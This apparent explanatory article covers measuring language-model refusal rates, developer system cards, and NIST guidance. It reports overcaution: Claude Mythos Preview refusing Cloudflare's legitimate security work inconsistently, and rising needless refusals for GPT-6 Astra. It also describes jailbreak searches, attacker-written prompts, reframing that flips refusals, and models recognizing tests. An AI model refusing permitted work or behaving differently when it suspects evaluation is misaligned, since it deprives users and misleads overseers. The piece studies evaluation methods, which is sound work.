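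Refusal rates can change a lot from one release to the next. On the results page for *RefusalBench*, published by Applied Scientific Intelligence, where Weidener and colleagues work, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of benign prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 77%, and Opus 4.8 refused 57%. The company tested Opus 4.8 later, after two of the three judges had changed, so some of the difference could come from the judging. These percentages don't show whether the refusals came from the models or from a filter.

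### How exclusions move the result

Excluding responses can bias the measured compliance rate, because what makes a response hard to count is often related to whether it is a refusal. Random exclusions would only make the estimate less precise, but exclusions are rarely random. The table shows how each of the usual exclusions can raise or lower the measured rate.

| What the tester drops | Compliance looks lower if | Compliance looks higher if |
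|---|---|---|
| Empty outputs | the model ran out of space while preparing an answer | the provider blocked the request |
| Cut-off outputs | most are long answers | most are long explanations of a refusal |
| Errors | long answers time out more often | some "errors" are really blocks |
| Unparseable labels | the judge refuses to label harmful text | the judge has trouble with unusual refusals |
| Responses on which judges disagree | most are really compliant | most are really refusals |
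| Ambiguous requests | the model usually complies with them | the model usually refuses them |

Blocked requests are easy to mistake for technical failures. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), o4-mini's provider returned error code 400, a general code for a bad request, with a message that a content filter had blocked the prompt. The researchers recorded a refusal and flagged it as a block. A script that dropped every error would have dropped this refusal.

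Counting a cut-off response can also mislead, because the harmful part may come after the cut. Larsen limited responses to 512 tokens, so a long preamble of warnings could have pushed any harmful instructions past the limit. *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer*, the demonstration page for a small study, reports that 14 of 75 prompts got a different label when the limit rose from 80 to 200 tokens.

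Filters can block the judge as well as the tested model. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to score material from TikTok, and its safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the inputs. Counting only the blocks they could trace to searches, the researchers found a rate of about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for gambling. The audit therefore undercounted the kinds of harmful content it was designed to find. Dropping unlabeled responses from a refusal test could hide compliance in the same way.

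Assigning a label to every blocked case avoids missing data but can introduce a different bias. *Harm or Humor* (2026) tested whether models recognize harmful humor, and it counted blocked outputs as "harmful" so that models would not benefit from having difficult items excluded. This rule counts a block as an error when the item is harmless, but it credits the model with a correct answer it never gave when the item is harmful. Blocks affected well under 1% of that study's samples, so the choice had little effect there.

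Excluding a small share of runs overall can still have a large effect on one model's success rate. Zhao and Lin ran 12 models through pairs of tasks, one permitted and one prohibited, and counted a pair as successful if the agent handled both correctly. They excluded 174 of 13,500 runs (1.3%), all on permitted tasks, because the agent had asked for verification and the test had no scripted reply. Counting these runs as failures lowered the models' success rates by 0.2 to 7.7 percentage points.

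Ambiguous requests are best removed before the run, for the same reason that rewordings should be checked before anyone sees the responses. In a separate part of their study, Zhao and Lin removed one of 28 tasks in advance because one of the test conditions had no clear meaning for that task.

### What happens when judges disagree

RefusalBench keeps responses on which the judges disagree. If all three judges choose different labels, the study records the most restrictive one. This happened for 257 of 12,684 responses, and 256 of them were labeled "indirect refusal", "direct refusal" or "non-responsive". Weidener and colleagues infer that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal.

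That conclusion doesn't follow. Only two of the five labels, compliance and partial compliance, fall outside that group, so any three different labels must include at least one from it. The rule then selects a label from the group even if the other two judges chose compliance and partial compliance. This can change the overall refusal rate by at most about two points, and only upward.

Larsen's flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when he excluded every response on which his two judges disagreed. His published counts show that this removed 3,813 of 35,005 responses. The filter kept 91% of the responses that at least one judge had labeled a refusal, but only 41% of those that at least one judge had labeled compliance. The compliance rate among the remaining responses was 4.5%, lower than either judge's own rate (5.6% and 8.3%).

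Suppose a request gets 19 clear refusals and one borderline answer on which the judges disagree. Dropping the borderline answer makes the request look perfectly stable, even if the model gave partial help. The fall in the flip rate therefore doesn't measure judge noise. The analysis is still useful as a sensitivity check because it shows that many flips remain when the judges agree.

### Putting bounds on the missing responses

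Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests and gets 970 refusals, 10 compliances and 20 results that the exclusion rules remove. Dropping the 20 gives a compliance rate of 10/980, or about 1.0%. Keeping them as unknown gives a range, because anywhere from none to all of them could be compliances. With $c$ compliances, $x$ unknown results and $n$ requests sent, the compliance rate $\theta$ in this sample satisfies

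$$\frac{c}{n} \le \theta \le \frac{c+x}{n}$$

The range here is 10/1,000 to 30/1,000, or 1.0% to 3.0%. The true rate could be three times the rate the tester gets by dropping the exclusions.

This range doesn't include sampling error. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval after dropping the 20 is about 0.6% to 1.9%. Combining the intervals for the two extreme cases gives about 0.5% to 4.3%. Collecting more responses would reduce the sampling error, but the extremes will stay two points apart if 2% of results remain unknown.

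Unknown results can make a flip rate much more uncertain. If the 1,000 responses consist of 20 for each of 50 requests, the 20 unknown results could belong to 20 different requests. A single unknown result leaves open whether an otherwise consistent request flipped, so the flip rate could be uncertain by up to 40 percentage points. In Larsen's comparison of judges, only 35 of 35,040 pairs of labels were unusable. Even if each affected a different request, the flip rate could change by at most about two percentage points.

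Worst-case bounds can be reassuring when few results are missing. The TikTok audit counted every blocked or unreadable item first as harmful and then as harmless. Its main rates moved by only one to three points, and the order of the countries it compared stayed the same.

In RefusalBench's follow-up test, the bounds on the refusal rate would have been far apart. One replacement judge labeled 58.1% of responses as non-responsive, although manual inspection found that those responses contained long technical answers. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% if non-responsive outputs counted as refusals and 15.0% if they didn't. With the instruction to refuse when in doubt, the figures were 77.2% and 31.1%. The instruction therefore appears to reduce R1's refusals under the first way of counting and increase them under the second.

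Weidener and colleagues chose the second way after discovering the fault. Their inspection supports that choice, but relabeling the affected responses with a working judge would have been better evidence. They disclosed the change and released the figures under the original rule, so readers can see how much the change affects the results.

### What a report should state

Testers should write their exclusion rules before seeing any results. The rules should cover blocks, empty and cut-off outputs, errors, unreadable labels, disagreements between judges and ambiguous requests. They should also specify when testers may retry a request, since repeating a blocked request until it gets through would hide the earlier blocks. If an unexpected fault makes a new rule necessary, testers should report the result with and without it.

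The report should then give the count at each step, separately for each model and test condition. For the example above, the record might look like this:

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 |
| Blocked by the provider | 12 |
| Timed out | 5 |
| Response received, label unreadable | 3 |
| Labeled as refusal | 970 |
| Labeled as compliance | 10 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate results with and without exclusions, and choose the result that fits the claim. For a claim about the service, the 12 blocked requests count as refusals and only eight results are unknown, so the compliance rate is between 1.0% and 1.8%. For a claim about how the model would respond to all 1,000 requests without the filter, the blocked requests are unknown too, and the range is 1.0% to 3.0%. Reading the three unlabeled responses and resending the five requests that timed out would narrow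 both ranges, but only a test without the filter could show how the model would respond to the 12 blocked requests.

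## What developers publish about refusals in their newest models

Developers usually publish refusal results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22. By November 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had completed its Gemini 4 range. The refusal results in the September system cards don't apply to these newer models.

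Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results after 19 days because it had misconfigured the tests. Anyone who cites a card should therefore give the version's date.

### What the cards measure

OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that its policies allow. Anthropic uses a harmless response rate. Neither is strictly a refusal rate, because a response can be safe or harmless without being a refusal. A model could alternate between refusing a request and giving safe partial help without changing its score.

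The table compares two of OpenAI's tests with Anthropic's summary of its harmlessness tests. A summary leaves out most methods, so a gap in the last column doesn't mean Anthropic's full card lacks the information.

| | GPT-6 Astra: fixed attacks | GPT-6 Astra: difficult user conversations | Claude Opus 5.5: summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of attacks resisted | Safe completion rate | Harmless response rate |
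| Number of requests and responses | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| Repeats per request | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| Languages | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| Turns | Fixed prompts, plus a separate multi-turn test | Conversations | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| Judge | Not stated | Graders, not described | Not in the summary |
| Judge checked against people | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
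| Error bars | 95% intervals | Significance of some changes | Margin of error for one result |
| Exclusions | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the summary |
| External filters | Off | Off | Not in the summary |
| Result | 91.5% to 98.3%, by category | On par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Slightly below Opus 5 on single-turn requests |

The missing information about the judge matters most when failures are rare. Astra resisted 98.2% of the attacks in one category, so the judge counted 1.8% as failures. If the judge flagged 1% of the safe responses as unsafe, more than half of those failures would be false alarms. If it flagged no safe responses but missed 30% of the unsafe ones, the true failure rate would be about 2.6%.

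### Astra's results on fixed attacks

For its fixed test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to get past the refusals of GPT models. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted, with 95% intervals.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) |
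| Biology, severe | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) | 89.5% (86.0–92.2) |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) | 90.5% (87.1–93.1) |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) |

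The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but part of it comes from how OpenAI built the test. The attackers wrote prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. In a separate post on Astra's safety, OpenAI compares Astra's 91.5% on cybersecurity with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% without giving the intervals or this explanation, so a reader could easily mistake it for a comparison on typical requests.

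To test whether Astra's training generalized, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This is a sensible design, but the table combines the two halves into one score, which is 91.5% for cybersecurity. If Astra resisted every cybersecurity attack in the other half, it resisted only 83% of those from the unfamiliar attacker. Separate scores would show how much the combined score depends on Astra's familiarity with the attacker.

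OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category contains, but readers can infer that the number is 400 for two of the models. All ten rates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, allowing for rounding, as they would be with 400 responses. All ten intervals also match a version of the Wilson interval for 400 independent responses. The other models' rates can't all be based on 400 responses, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 21.6% of the moderate violence attacks, and no whole number out of 400 rounds to 21.6%. OpenAI may have dropped some results or scored them differently, and either would affect the comparison.

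The intervals are also too narrow if many attacks share a trick or an underlying request. If the 400 attacks were ten versions each of 40 requests, and results for the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for correlated responses would reduce the effective sample size to about 73 independent attacks.

The card includes a different test for biology, with scores for severe, dual-use and benign requests. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe requests, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so the apparent rate of needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so a reader can't tell whether the change on benign requests is real.

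For cybersecurity, OpenAI also averages safety scores that run from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe). This average can't be converted into a compliance rate, because an average of 0.95 could mean that 5% of responses scored 0 or that 10% scored 0.5, if the rest scored 1.

### Tests that adapt to the model

In OpenAI's multi-turn test, an attacker reads each response and changes its approach. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. This measures resistance to persistent users much more directly than an average over single responses does. Extra attempts can lower the score but never raise it, so any score from this test needs to include the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training.

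OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help despite its safety training. It found new ones that got help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and then added defences. Four private organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

The internal result shows that OpenAI's search method can find weaknesses in Astra. The outside result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't report how often these organizations' methods succeed against a model with a known weakness. The testers may also have gotten disallowed responses even though they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, because those criteria also considered how useful a jailbroken model remained for an attacker.

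### A new model that refuses less

The changes reported in Anthropic's summary differ by type of request, so a single trend for "newer models" would be misleading. Compared with Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations.

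Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. A developer that cites Opus 5.5's broadly similar overall performance as evidence of stability would have to explain these changes.

### Which system the result describes

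OpenAI turned external filters off for both tests in the comparison table, so the results describe Astra's own behavior rather than that of the system users get. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the developer interface (API) without a system prompt.

The type of account can make an even larger difference. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a less restrictive service called Daybreak Blue. On a test that asked for working demonstrations of security flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can also set Astra to refuse more cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A claim that "Astra refuses to write exploits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of account.

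Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a request to Fable is blocked, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An outside tester who labels that answer without recording the block would attribute the older model's behavior to Fable 5.2.

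Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. TecAdmin describes the same figure as a fall in blocks on *legitimate* requests. If the figure covers all blocks, part of the drop could be harmful requests that now get through. Supporting TecAdmin's more favorable reading would require labeling a sample of requests to both versions and counting correct and incorrect blocks separately.

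### Why near-perfect scores are hard to compare

Developers' scores on plain harmful requests have been close to 100% for some time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4, and concluded that the newer model refused more reliably. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed nearly three times as often as Opus 4.6. Whether a difference of that size is real depends on how many responses were scored.

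On severe violence, Astra resisted 98.3% of the attacks, which would be about seven failures in 400. Suppose a successor failed on three of the same 400 prompts, for a score of 99.3%. The evidence for the successor would be strongest if it failed only where Astra also failed. The results would then differ on four prompts, all in the successor's favor. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur one time in eight. If they failed on entirely different prompts, the results would differ on ten, seven of them in the successor's favor, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The test would not establish that the successor is better in either case.

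Above 99%, testers need much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 99.0% from one of 99.5%, a tester would need about 4,700 independent responses from each model. Even a perfect score on 400 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

OpenAI introduced a harder test, made up of difficult user conversations, after its standard tests had become "relatively saturated". It chose cases in which existing models did not yet respond well. Harder cases produce more failures, which makes models easier to compare, but OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

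A larger sample doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it recognizes a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks were not refusal tests, so the figures don't show how often Astra recognizes a refusal test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict.

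### Cloudflare's experience with Mythos Preview

*Project Glasswing*, a post Cloudflare published on May 18, 2026, describes refusals by Claude Mythos Preview when the internet infrastructure company used it to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare attributes the refusals to the model itself because the version it received lacked the additional safeguards of generally available models.

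In one case, Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same. In another, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, and it gave a different answer when Cloudflare framed the request differently. The same request could also produce different outcomes on different runs.

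These cases show that Mythos Preview does not always treat equivalent security requests alike. Cloudflare concludes that the model's own refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and the examples support that conclusion.

Cloudflare's examples can't show how often the inconsistency occurs, because Cloudflare doesn't give the number of requests, refusals or repeated runs. People also tend to remember and write about surprising cases, so there could have been two consistent refusals for each example or a thousand.

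The examples also don't establish that framing caused each change. If Mythos Preview refused a request half the time, a refusal followed by an agreement would occur in a quarter of all pairs of runs, even if the framing stayed the same. To separate the effect of framing from chance, Cloudflare would have needed to run each framing many times and compare the refusal rates. It probably could have, since its system typically ran about fifty agents at once, each on a narrow task.

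Cloudflare was testing its own code, so these were also refusals of legitimate work, and they don't directly show that Mythos Preview would help an attacker. But an attacker can claim to own the target code, and the model may have no way to check. A framing that gets a legitimate request accepted might also work for a malicious one.

Anthropic's harmless response rate of 97.84% is an average over its test requests. Cloudflare observed responses to individual tasks changing from refusal to compliance in long sessions with code and tools, which does not contradict that average.

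### What outsiders can check without the prompts

OpenAI reports the results of its refusal tests but does not publish the full prompt sets, and its descriptions of the tests do not explain why. The results suggest that one reason is the risk of misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks without its external safeguards, so publishing them would give people prompts that work on at least one capable model. Publishing the difficult user conversations would raise a privacy problem because they draw on real use. Developers could also train on published prompts, which would make a high score less meaningful.

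These are good reasons to keep the prompts private, but not to withhold the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, the exclusions or the judge's error rates. OpenAI could also publish separate results for the unfamiliar attacker without revealing any attacks. An auditor could check the rest under a confidentiality agreement, including whether the prompts are really different from one another and whether people agree with the judge.

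SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, used its own prompts to test Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. A request counted as refused if it was blocked or if a panel of model judges considered the response non-substantive.

SecureBio's 82.9% is far below Astra's score of 0.998 on OpenAI's own severe biology requests. Both figures could be right, because the two organizations used different requests and may have judged responses by different standards. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the responses it didn't count as refusals varied substantially in risk. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's score could think that Astra refuses nearly all dangerous biology requests. To find out how much of the gap reflects real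 danger, experts would have to read the 17.1% of responses that SecureBio didn't count as refusals.

Independent testers without special access can send their own requests to the public service, repeat them and publish how they labeled the responses. They can measure how the service behaves for their type of account, but they can't turn off its filters to check what OpenAI reports about the model alone.

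## Official guidance on evaluation: NIST and the European Union

Governments have begun to publish guidance, mostly voluntary, on testing language models. Some of it covers details that developers leave out of their system cards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, has issued a draft guide to benchmark testing and a report on the statistics involved. An international network of public institutes has also issued a guide. Of the texts discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act creates binding duties, and a voluntary code supplies most of the detail.

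### NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks

On January 30, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and accepted comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as tests that run a fixed set of items and score the responses automatically. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models, and outside evaluators.

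The international network's guide still cited the initial public draft in July. Anyone who claims that a test follows NIST AI 800-2 should therefore name the draft and its date, and shouldn't call it a standard. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since moved on to other subjects. On November 24 it asked for comments on a different draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

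*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) recommends that evaluators start by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also record whether a benchmark measures this directly or only measures something related to it. For a refusal claim, evaluators would need to decide before testing whether they are claiming a high average, a steady average, a steady label or a clean set.

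The draft treats test settings as part of the result. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, lists temperature and reasoning effort among the settings to document, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of an agent's budget. The summary also describes canary strings, unique sequences placed in a test set so that evaluators can check whether a model saw the set in training. A model trained on the test's harmful requests could refuse all of them and still comply with similar ones.

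The draft is less demanding about repeated runs. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it lists the number of trials per item as a setting and discusses it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft's statistical section separates two sources of variation, the random sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format, which matters a great deal for refusals.

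According to Smith, the draft calls for reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and for limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also suggests considering item-level results alongside averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With item-level results, readers could calculate a flip rate that the developer had not reported. If OpenAI had followed this advice for GPT-6 Astra's fixed attacks, readers would not have had to infer the number of prompts from the rounding of the percentages.

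It is debatable how far this guidance applies to refusals. The draft focuses on capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also suit properties such as robustness. Smith reports that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. A fixed list of harmful requests has a stable structure, but people disagree about how to judge partial compliance, and the requests don't stay stable when an attacker adapts to each response.

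NIST's center, CAISI, addresses misuse in other work. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, has a section on safeguards. The company Scale AI also worked with the center to build DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and they usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These results show how often models answer such questions but provide little evidence about whether a given model would make the same choice twice.

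### Objections from Princeton and from civil-rights groups

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it will fail, and how bad its failures are. Accuracy had risen steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Because the tasks were ordinary agent work, the results don't show that the reliability of refusals has lagged too.

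The Princeton University researchers' case for repeated runs applies more directly to refusals. Of two models with the same average score, one may fail on the same few tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run, and they can't be distinguished from a single run. The researchers prefer consistent failures because developers can find and repair them. It is less clear that consistent failures are better for refusals, because if a model always complies with a request it should refuse, an attacker can rely on that failure until somebody repairs it.

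Five runs would be a modest requirement, since they would usually fail to detect a compliance rate of 5%. The researchers also ask NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. In a refusal test, reporting severity would mean distinguishing a vague hint from working instructions.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups objects that a well-run test can still miss important harms. The groups ask for tests of whether a system treats people differently because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. They also want stricter standards for housing, lending, employment and similar fields, with human review and monitoring after release.

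A model can discriminate in this way through its refusals. Suppose it refuses 2% of mortgage questions when the user's name suggests one ethnic group and 10% when the name suggests another. If a test has equal numbers of questions for each group, the average refusal rate is 6%, and it may stay at 6% through every repeat and rewording while the difference between the groups persists.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested how language models recommend homes to buyers, and two of its practical findings apply to any refusal test. First, people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. Second, the provider of a judge model may withdraw it, which NFHA calls a significant operational challenge. A tester who switches judges partway through a series can't tell whether the model or the judge caused a change in the refusal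 rate. RefusalBench's later result for Claude Opus 4.8 has this problem. Keeping the old responses and relabeling them with the new judge solves most of it.

The coalition asks NIST to "require" several of these steps, but developers don't have to follow a voluntary guide. A law or procurement contract could make the steps mandatory by referring to the guide. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the related problem that insurers and certifiers will rely on results from a single date even though models change afterwards, and asks for guidance on when to retest.

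### NIST AI 800-3, on what an accuracy figure estimates

NIST published a second document, AI 800-3, in February 2026, a statistical report that, like the draft, imposes no obligations. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the agency's summary, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as the same. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the accuracy it would have on the larger population of similar items.

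The same distinction applies to refusals. If a test contains 100 harmful requests, the benchmark refusal rate is the rate a tester would find by sending those 100 requests an unlimited number of times. The generalized refusal rate is the rate over all the requests that the 100 are supposed to represent. A statement such as "the model refuses requests for help with weapons" is nearly always about the generalized rate, though developers tend to try to measure the benchmark rate.

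The best estimate can be about the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. Let $n$ be the number of requests and $m$ the number of responses to each. Let $W$ be the average variance among responses to the same request, and $B$ the variance of the true refusal rates between requests. The squared standard errors are then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{W}{nm}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

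The generalized interval is wider because it accounts for the other requests the tester might have picked. More responses to the same 100 requests reduce the uncertainty about those requests, but they don't show whether a different 100 would be easier or harder to refuse. The table gives 95% intervals for a model that refuses 90% of the time, with $B = 0.04$ and $W = 0.05$.

| Requests | Responses to each | Interval for the benchmark rate | Interval for the generalized rate |
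|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±4.4 points | ±5.9 points |
| 100 | 20 | ±1.0 | ±4.0 |
| 100 | 200 | ±0.3 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |

Increasing the responses per request from 20 to 200 requires ten times as many responses and barely changes the generalized interval. The last row has the same 2,000 responses as the second row, but its generalized interval is less than half as wide.

A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the items' scores by the square root of the number of items. NIST points out that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population. A developer could truthfully report that a new model refuses more of a particular test set than the old one, even though the evidence that it refuses more requests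 of that kind in general is weak.

### A mixed model for refusals

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression for outcomes such as yes or no that treats some terms as random draws from a population. It fitted such regressions to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. None of the benchmarks tests refusals, but the method needs little change to analyze them.

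Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a model refuses variant $j$ of request $i$. A simple mixed model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij}, \qquad a_i \sim N(0,\sigma_a^2), \quad b_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

The left side is the log-odds of refusal, which can take any value, unlike a probability. On the right, $\mu$ is the general level, $a_i$ is the effect of the request and $b_{ij}$ is the effect of the wording. If $\mu = 3$, the model refuses a typical variant of a typical request 95% of the time. A request with $a_i = -2$ lowers that to 73%, and a wording of that request with $b_{ij} = -1$ lowers it to 50%.

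A large estimated spread $\sigma_a$ means that refusals depend mostly on what the user asks for, and a large $\sigma_b$ means that they depend heavily on wording. NIST interprets spreads similarly for two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Compared with results on questions about logical fallacies, the models' results on questions about small tables were more consistent for each question but varied more from question to question. In a refusal test, the same analysis could separate requests that a model reliably grants from those it grants occasionally.

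The tester still has to decide which terms to treat as fixed. For a claim about 50 named requests in the exact wordings tested, both the requests and the wordings are fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from sampling the responses. For a claim that the model refuses those 50 requests however users word them, the requests are fixed but the wordings are a sample. For a claim about weapons requests in general, the tester has to treat both as samples, which gives the widest interval of the three.

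Converting $\mu$ straight into a percentage gives the wrong refusal rate. With $\mu = 3$ and a combined standard deviation of 2 for the request and wording effects, the model refuses the typical variant 95% of the time, but the average over all variants is only about 87%. The average is lower because a variant's refusal rate can fall almost 95 points below the typical variant's but can rise at most five points above it. A developer who reports the converted $\mu$ would therefore overstate the refusal rate by about eight points.

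*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model of this kind with a random effect for each prompt, so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence. The model has no random effect for wording. Estimating one would require several variants of each request.

### Where the mixed model fails

NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages, though the models also provide some ways to check those assumptions. Several of the assumptions are doubtful for refusals.

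The requests should be a random sample from the population the claim covers, or at least resemble one. OpenAI's attacks on Astra had been written to defeat earlier models, so a mixed-effects model fitted to them would describe only attacks of that kind. The resulting interval could be very narrow and still not apply to ordinary users.

The request effects should follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. They don't if a language model grants 5% of requests every time and refuses the rest every time, because the requests then form two separate groups. The fitted statistical model may then predict many requests that are refused only some of the time, when there are none. Plotting each request's refusal rate is a simple check if there are enough responses per request.

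After the statistical model accounts for request and wording, the remaining variation should be independent from response to response. Near-identical responses at temperature 0 are not a problem if the tester wants to know only about that setting. But if the provider changes its filter halfway through the test, many responses will shift together for a reason not included in the equation. The same happens when ten requests come from one template. The tester can add a term for the date or the template if the records include it.

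The equation also assumes the labels are correct. If a judge consistently mistakes one style of refusal for compliance, the error will look like a property of the requests that provoke that style. NIST uses its estimates of item difficulty to find questionable items. A refusal tester could similarly read the responses to the requests with the most extreme estimates to look for labeling errors.

Finally, the method needs some failures. If the language model refuses every request, the log-odds have no finite best estimate, and any interval the software prints depends on its default settings or on prior assumptions. In that case, the simpler upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests, is easier to defend. Mixed models are therefore more useful for refusal rates well below 100% than for the near-perfect scores that developers like to publish.

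### The international network's guide

In July 2026, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union completed a joint guide for outside evaluators. The group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the group's first guidance on best practice. The guide builds on NIST's draft and, like it, is voluntary.

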